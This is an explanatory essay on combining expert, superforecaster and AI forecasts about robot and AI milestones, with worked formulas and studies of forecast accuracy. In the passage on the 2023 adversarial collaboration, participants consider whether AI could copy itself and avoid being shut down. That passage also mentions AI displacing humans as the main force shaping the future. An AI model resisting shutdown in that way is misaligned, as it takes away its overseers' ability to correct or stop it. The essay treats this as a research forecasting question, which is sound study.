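Self-driving cars still have trouble with unusual situations. In November 2026 California barred Waymo from its freeways after cars drove into active construction zones, and the company then stopped using freeways nationwide, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Federal investigators are also examining why its cars kept passing stopped school buses after a software update meant to prevent this. A forecast based only on average safety would have missed the freeway ban, since Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the construction zone incidents.

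It is also unknown whether driverless taxis can make money. Hong (2026) reports in *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion* that the Alphabet division that includes Waymo lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter of 2026 on revenue of $372 million. The division also contains other ventures, so Waymo's own losses may be smaller. Sceptics who doubt that driverless taxis will be profitable could still be right, although those who said the taxis would not work as a public service were wrong.

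The Chinese company Baidu also runs a large service, Apollo Go. It had a presence in 30 cities by October 2026 and covered about 34 million kilometers autonomously in the third quarter, according to 杨 (2026), in *百度Q3财报*. That city count isn't comparable with Waymo's 15 because it includes places, such as London and Hong Kong, where Baidu is still testing.

### When sceptics were wrong about money

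Sceptics can also go wrong by assuming that investors share their doubts. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, predicted that investment in humanoid robots would fall as companies struggled to find products that customers wanted. Investment instead roughly doubled, from $1.4 billion in 2024 to about $3 billion in 2025, according to State of AI's *Why We Were Wrong About Humanoids*.

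One company, Figure, raised more than $1 billion of the 2025 total. Investors valued it at $39 billion, 15 times its valuation 19 months earlier. But the prediction would have been wrong even without that deal, because the remaining $2 billion or so was about 40% more than the 2024 total.

The forecasters had good reasons to doubt that humanoids were ready for customers. By their own account, they wrongly assumed that investors would wait for evidence of demand. Investors were instead paying for the chance that foundation models would make general-purpose robots possible. Few humanoids were doing useful work in 2025, so the forecasters may have been right about the robots' readiness even though they misjudged investors.

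But the two questions are connected, because money pays for factories, engineers and people to record training data, all of which could bring capable robots sooner. A forecaster who expected funding to dry up in 2025 should therefore have moved some predicted dates for robots earlier when funding doubled instead. How much earlier depends on whether a lack of money is holding robots back. More money would help with a shortage of data, for example, but less with a problem that nobody yet knows how to solve.

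### What larger studies found

Individual cases like these are easy to cherry-pick. Studies that grade many forecasts by the same rules are more reliable, although most cover technology in general rather than robots in particular.

*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) compared past forecasts with what happened and tested whether nine attributes of a forecast were related to its accuracy. Only the forecasting method and the time horizon had a statistically significant effect. Near-term forecasts were more accurate than long-term ones, and quantitative methods, such as extending a trend, were more accurate than qualitative ones.

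However, the events experts predicted were the most likely to happen at all, while quantitative methods were best at predicting when. If this also holds for robots, a roboticist's opinion is most valuable on whether a robot will ever be able to do a task, and a trend is more useful for estimating the date. But many robot milestones have no trend to extend. There is one for the number of rides Waymo provides, but nobody has a long series of data on how well robots wash dishes in unfamiliar homes.

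The study also found that forecasts were about as likely to be too late as too early, which is a reason not to add a few years to every technology forecast to correct for hype. The dates executives promised for self-driving cars were much too early, but the date Brooks predicted for driverless taxis in San Francisco was too late. Forecasts about computers and about autonomous or robotic technology were more accurate than others, but the researchers could not explain why.

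Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-term forecasts of military technologies for a 20–30 year horizon*, examined forecasts from the 1990s about military technology in 2020. Specialists used public information to judge how far each forecast had come true, and overall accuracy was quite high. It was higher for technologies that gather or process information than for those that act physically on the world. Because robots do both, forecasters have a reason to be less confident about robots' hands and batteries than about the software that controls them, although military technologies and household robots differ in most other ways.

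The most direct comparison of expert predictions with trend-based ones comes from energy. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts for the energy transition* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) compares two sets of cost predictions for six energy technologies with actual costs in 2019. Researchers had earlier collected one set from experts, and Meng, Way and colleagues calculated the other by applying simple models to the data available at the time.

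One type of model assumes that costs fall by a constant percentage each year. The other, known as Wright's law, assumes that they fall by a constant percentage each time total production to date doubles. If that percentage is $r$ and production doubles $d$ times, a product that cost $C_0$ at the start will cost

$$C = C_0 (1 - r)^d$$

Suppose a robot costs $20,000 to make and the cost falls by 15% each time the total number of robots ever made doubles. After five doublings, when that total is 32 times as large, a robot will cost about $8,900. A forecaster still has to predict how soon those doublings will come, which depends largely on whether robots become useful.

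The models' central predictions were closer to the actual costs than the experts' were, and the actual costs fell within the models' ranges much more often. The experts' ranges were too narrow.

Both the experts and the models underestimated progress in almost all of the technologies. In the XPT, however, experts and superforecasters were much too optimistic about green hydrogen and carbon capture. Because forecasters have erred in both directions on physical energy technology, neither result justifies moving their dates for robots earlier or later by a fixed amount.

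None of these three studies included superforecasters. There also seem to be no superforecasts from 2018 of the events Brooks predicted, so we can't tell whether superforecasters would have done better than he did on taxis in San Francisco. The studies show that extrapolating trends often predicts timing more accurately than expert judgment does. Superforecasters also use trends, but they adjust them by judgment, and nobody has tested whether those adjustments improve forecasts about robots.

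## How to use two forecasts that disagree

Neither experts nor superforecasters have a good enough record on robots to justify ignoring the other group, so someone with a forecast from each should usually combine them. The best way to do that depends on why they disagree. A sensible procedure is:

1. Check that both groups answered the same question.
2. Compare the gap between the groups with the spread of opinion inside each.
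3. Find the step in the reasoning where they part.
4. Weight each group by its record on that kind of step.
5. Combine the forecasts.

Suppose the median expert gives the hypothetical dishwasher robot from earlier a 40% chance of being on sale by the end of 2030, and the median superforecaster gives it 20%.

### Checking that the gap is real

If the experts' survey counted robots that a remote operator occasionally rescues and the superforecasters' survey did not, the difference in wording could explain the whole gap between 40% and 20%. An average of the two forecasts would then not answer either question. The survey dates also matter, because a forecast made before a big advance may be lower only because it is older.

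If the wording and dates match, the next step is to compare the spread of answers within each group. Suppose the middle half of experts answered from 20% to 60%, and the middle half of superforecasters from 10% to 40%. With that much overlap, as on driverless taxis, a forecaster's reasons are more informative than the forecaster's group. If the middle half of experts instead ran from 35% to 45%, and the middle half of superforecasters from 15% to 25%, the groups would clearly hold different views.

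Forecasts given as dates are best converted into probabilities before anyone combines them, because nobody can average "2035" with "never".

### Finding where the forecasters part

Suppose the robot can go on sale by the end of 2030 only if a laboratory has it working reliably by the end of 2028. Each group's forecast is then the chance that a laboratory succeeds multiplied by the chance that a company gets the robot on sale in time if it does. The same headline forecasts can come from two quite different disagreements:

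| | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| They disagree about the laboratory | 80% × 50% = 40% | 40% × 50% = 20% |
| They disagree about the sale | 50% × 80% = 40% | 50% × 40% = 20% |

If the groups disagree about whether the laboratory will succeed, its success will move both forecasts to 50% and close the gap. If they disagree about whether a sale would follow, the same success will move experts to 80% and superforecasters to 40%, which doubles the gap.

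METR tried this kind of test with the Forecasting Research Institute. They asked eight experts and ten superforecasters for the chance that, before 2029, AI progress would run at about three times its recent pace for two years. The medians were 20% for experts and 8% for superforecasters. Participants then repeated the forecast, assuming that AI had outdone human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month. The medians became 20.5% and 18%, so the gap shrank from 12 percentage points to 2.5. Most of the original disagreement therefore seems to have been about whether AI would become that capable in time. Assuming that AI had beaten people at day-long research tasks made little difference, because many participants already expected that.

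Experts and superforecasters disagreed widely about how faster AI would affect the world. Experts gave a median probability above 18% to each of four extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving in a year, while superforecasters gave each less than 0.5%. The two groups still disagreed when they assumed a threefold or even tenfold acceleration. Superforecasters doubted that AI would have such effects partly because of technical and physical barriers.

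If the same pattern holds for robots, a breakthrough in robot software would lead the groups to agree on what robots can do, but they would still disagree about how many homes will have one. The pilot is weak evidence for this, since it had only 18 participants and no questions about robots. METR also warns that some of the summary figures are fragile, because participants' answers to several questions differed by orders of magnitude.

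Interviews can help find the questions that matter most. In *Conditional Trees*, Tegan, Jhrosenberg and colleagues (2024) asked 21 experts and three superforecasters which events would most change their estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. The researchers turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions, and eight skilled forecasters, nearly all of them superforecasters, estimated how much each answer would change their minds. Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions on forecasting sites.

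Even the best intermediate question about extinction by 2100 was worth only about 6% as much as learning the final answer. Good intermediate questions should be easier to find for robots, because a dishwasher robot in 2030 is much closer to things we can observe. For example, a roboticist might ask whether robots reach a certain error rate in unfamiliar kitchens, and a superforecaster might ask whether a factory opens.

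### Weighting and combining

If the groups disagree about what a laboratory can achieve, their AI forecasts are the most relevant record, and experts did better on those in the 2022 tournament. If they disagree about factories, prices and permits, the tournament's climate technology results slightly favor superforecasters. Both records are limited, so they justify giving the group with the better record at most about twice the weight of the other.

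The simplest way to combine the forecasts is a weighted average. If experts give probability $p_E$, superforecasters give $p_S$, and experts get weight $w$, the combined forecast is

$$p = w\,p_E + (1 - w)\,p_S$$

With equal weights, the weighted average of 40% and 20% is 30%. This average suits someone who thinks one group has the right view but doesn't know which. The weight on the experts' forecast is then the probability that the experts are right.

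The main alternative is to average log odds. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so 40% corresponds to odds of 2/3 and 20% to odds of 1/4. The formula is

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = w\ln\frac{p_E}{1-p_E} + (1-w)\ln\frac{p_S}{1-p_S}$$

With equal weights, this amounts to multiplying the two odds and taking the square root:

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{3} \times \frac{1}{4}} \approx 0.41$$

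Odds of 0.41 correspond to a probability of about 29%, one point below the plain average. The choice of formula matters less here than the choice of weights, and even the weights don't matter very much:

| Weight on experts | Average of probabilities | Average of log odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 25% | 24% |
| 1/3 | 27% | 26% |
| 1/2 | 30% | 29% |
| 2/3 | 33% | 32% |
| 3/4 | 35% | 34% |

The formulas give very different answers when one forecast is close to 0 or 1. If superforecasters had said 1%, a plain average with 40% would give 20.5%, but averaging the log odds would give about 8%. Log odds reflect ratios, so lowering a forecast from 1% to 0.1% changes the log-odds average substantially but barely changes the plain average.

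That makes log odds risky when people can't tell small probabilities apart. Rodriguez and Harris (2024) give an example in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, an interview with the institute's research director. Members of the public put the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100 at 2%. After seeing the true probabilities of some rare events, the same people said one in 30 million. Robot forecasts for 2030 are usually far enough from zero to avoid this problem, but a forecast of 0.01% for a household robot would be suspect.

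### When to go further than the average

Both formulas give an answer between the two forecasts. Some forecasters then push the result toward 0 or 1, which is known as extremizing, by multiplying the combined log odds by a number $a$ greater than 1:

$$\ln\frac{p_{\text{new}}}{1-p_{\text{new}}} = a\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

With $a = 1.5$, the 29% forecast falls to 21%.

Pushing a forecast is justified when the groups have different evidence that points the same way. Suppose both groups would start from a base rate of 10%, or odds of 1/9. Experts then see an unpublished laboratory result that raises their odds sixfold, to 2/3. Superforecasters never hear about that result, but they discover that gear factories are expanding quickly, which raises their odds 2.25-fold, to 1/4. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, someone who knows both should multiply the effects:

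$$\frac{1}{9} \times 6 \times 2.25 = 1.5$$

Odds of 1.5 mean a probability of 60%, which is higher than either group's forecast.

Extremizing would have moved the average forecast in the wrong direction here, from 29% down to 21%. The usual formula treats 50% as the forecast of someone who knows nothing, so it counts any forecast below 50% as evidence against the event. But if the base rate is 10%, forecasts of 20% and 40% are both evidence for the event. If the base rate were 50%, the same two forecasts would combine to 14%, and lowering the average would make sense.

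Multiplying the effects is a mistake if both groups have the same evidence. If experts and superforecasters all raised their forecasts after watching the same impressive video, multiplying the effects would count the video twice. LEAP's panelists read the same background material with each question and have access to much of the same news, so they probably share a large part of their evidence. The best check is to read their rationales and see whether the two groups rely on different facts.

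Extremizing can make a combined forecast worse, as it would have in the 2022 tournament. The two groups' average probabilities for the four AI outcomes were about 25% and 10%. Averaging their log odds gives 16%, and extremizing with $a = 1.5$ lowers that to about 7%, but all four outcomes happened.

Averaging the two forecasts can't correct an error that both groups share. Karger warns against assuming the truth lies between the forecasts, partly because of who agrees to take part. Three superforecasters told him they didn't want to join the tournament because they thought the experts were wrong about the risks. The most worried experts may also have stayed away, because they preferred to spend their time reducing the risks. Surveys about robots could have similar gaps if, for example, the engineers closest to a product launch are too busy to answer.

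### Testing a decision against both forecasts

Whether the two forecasts lead to different decisions often matters more than the number produced by combining them. Rodriguez and Harris quote Karger's advice to work through a decision using each group's forecast and see whether the result changes.

Suppose a developer can spend $1,000 per apartment now to make the kitchen suitable for a robot. Refitting the kitchen later would cost $4,000, but would be necessary only if the robot goes on sale by the end of 2030. Spending the money now is cheaper on average if the chance of the robot going on sale by then is above 25%. At the superforecasters' 20%, waiting has an expected cost of $800, so the developer should wait. At the experts' 40%, the expected cost is $1,600, so the developer should spend the money now. The decision depends on how much weight the developer gives each forecast, so it is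 worth finding out why the groups disagree.

If refitting cost $10,000, the break-even point would fall to 10%. Spending the money now would then be worthwhile under either forecast, so the developer wouldn't need to decide which one to trust.

### What the outcome would teach

When 2030 ends, the result will be evidence about the forecasters as well as about robots. If the robot is on sale, experts gave that outcome twice the probability that superforecasters did, so the odds favor the experts by

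$$\frac{0.4}{0.2} = 2 \text{ to } 1$$

If it isn't, superforecasters gave that outcome 80% and experts gave it 60%, so the odds favor the superforecasters by

$$\frac{0.8}{0.6} = \frac{4}{3}, \text{ or 4 to 3}$$

The arrival of the robot would be stronger evidence because both groups thought it less likely than not.

The outcome of one milestone is weak evidence about which group forecasts better. Someone who trusted the groups equally beforehand should give experts a weight of 2/3 if the dishwasher robot arrives, and superforecasters a weight of 4/7 if it doesn't. If experts again say 40% and superforecasters 20%, this time about an unrelated milestone, the combined forecast would be 33% if the robot had arrived and 29% if it hadn't, compared with 30% under equal weights.

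It takes many milestones to establish firmly which group's forecasts are more accurate. If the experts always gave a 40% chance and the superforecasters always gave 20%, and the experts' figure was correct, the evidence would typically favor the experts by 10 to 1 after about 22 unrelated milestones. If the superforecasters' figure was correct, it would take about 25 to favor them as strongly. The same number of related milestones would provide less evidence.

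This comparison also can't show that both groups are wrong. If the true chance were 80%, the robot would probably arrive and the experts' forecast would get more weight, even though 40% was much too low.

### Whether discussion closes the gap

Instead of combining the forecasts, an organizer could ask the two groups to talk until they agree. The Forecasting Research Institute has tried this twice with little success, but both attempts concerned threats to humanity, not robots.

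In the 2022 tournament, the organizers paid prizes to participants whose explanations teammates found most useful. According to Karger, the experts' estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100 fell from 6% to 3%, and the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. The gap shrank from 5.5 to 2.6 percentage points, but the experts' estimate was still about eight times the superforecasters', down from 12 times at the start. Karger does not put much weight on even this change, since news about AI safety could have caused it.

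Some of the arguments made no progress. An expert would cite the estimates in a book by the philosopher Toby Ord, and a superforecaster would reply that these were just one person's opinion. The format may have made this worse. In comments under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, participants complain about hastily written notes, replies that took more than a week, and teammates who mostly went by anonymous usernames. One commenter puts the dropout rate at 51% among experts and 19% among superforecasters.

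*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes the Forecasting Research Institute's second, much more intensive attempt, in April and May 2023. Eleven people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, spent eight weeks reading, writing and holding video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant 31. By the end, both sides could summarize each other's arguments well, but the worried group's median estimate of the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 fell only from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun giving the danger more attention, so some of the worried group's small drop came from outside events.

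The participants also looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and bring their forecasts closer together. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Participants expected the answer to reduce a typical gap of 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. The Forecasting Research Institute points out that people who disagree this strongly are unlikely to find one question that would settle their disagreement, because they would already disagree less if such a question existed.

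The debate was more useful for showing what the two groups disagreed about. Both saw roughly a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outdo people at more than 95% of economically important mental work. But the worried group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics expected this in 2450. Sceptics tended to assume the world changes slowly and to distrust arguments with many theoretical steps. Some also argued that AI would need strong physical abilities to do severe harm. Forecasters with these views would probably also expect robots to spread slowly, even if they agreed with the optimists about robots' abilities.

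Discussion will probably work better for robots. The institute chose the 22 participants because they disagreed strongly, and nobody will know for decades who was right about 2100. Karger and colleagues suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when the outcome is unlikely to embarrass them. Embarrassment is a much greater risk for a forecaster who gives a probability that a robot will go on sale by 2030. Karger also says that the 2022 tournament collected too little data on short-range questions to measure whether discussion had brought the groups together on those.

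Disputes between scientists provide some evidence about how people handle disagreements that data can help to resolve. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars who had worked on joint studies with their opponents whether either side had changed its beliefs. About 34% said yes, 24% said no and 41% said it was complicated. Some in the last group had learned when each side's theory held. Experts and superforecasters might similarly agree that robots will soon be capable but will take years to manufacture in large numbers.

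### AI forecasters as a third opinion

AI systems can now supply another forecast for almost any question. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on the institute's forecasting benchmark. The leading system, from Cassi AI, searches for recent information, combines forecasts from several models, and uses another model to review the reasoning before it gives a final probability.

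The benchmark has two kinds of questions. Computers generate one kind from regularly updated data, such as economic statistics and share prices. AI matched the superforecasters on these in May, but they suit a machine that can quickly look up past data and calculate base rates. The other kind comes from forecasting sites and prediction markets, and often concerns one-off events that require more judgment. In July, Cassi's system became the first to rank above the superforecasters' median on those as well.

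Calling a system "indistinguishable" from superforecasters doesn't prove that the two are equally accurate. For Cassi's system, the test gave a p-value of 0.41, which means that if they were equally accurate, a gap at least as large would occur by chance 41% of the time. The superforecasters in the comparison also made their forecasts in 2024, so the institute has to estimate how they would have done on later questions. It planned to collect new forecasts from them in fall 2026.

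We also don't know how well this skill carries over to questions about robots. A system appears on the main leaderboard only 50 days after submission, so an early ranking reflects questions that resolve within weeks. The blog Astral Codex Ten notes that forecasting research in general concentrates on short-term questions, because scientists don't want to wait decades for results.

AI forecasters could be especially useful for finding where experts and superforecasters disagree, since they can answer hundreds of "if this, then what?" questions cheaply. But according to Astral Codex Ten, the institute found about a year earlier that AI systems did significantly worse on such questions than on ordinary ones. Specialists the blog consulted in 2026 thought AI still trailed top superforecasters on them.

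AI forecasters may also make the same mistakes about AI as human forecasters. Astral Codex Ten reports that human and AI superforecasters have both underestimated AI progress every year. In summer 2026 they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year. Asking an AI forecaster to adopt the views of people who expect rapid progress doesn't fix this, because the forecaster raises all its forecasts about AI without working out what those views imply. If robot progress depends on better AI, forecasts about robots could be too low for the same reason.

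A third forecast should therefore not automatically get a third of the weight. Suppose an AI system gives the dishwasher robot a 25% chance. With equal weights, the average of 40%, 20% and 25% is 28%. But if the system relies on much the same base rates and news as superforecasters, two thirds of the weight goes to forecasts based on similar information. Giving experts half the weight and splitting the rest equally between superforecasters and the AI system produces 31%. The AI forecast deserves more weight if its explanation includes relevant evidence that neither human group considered.
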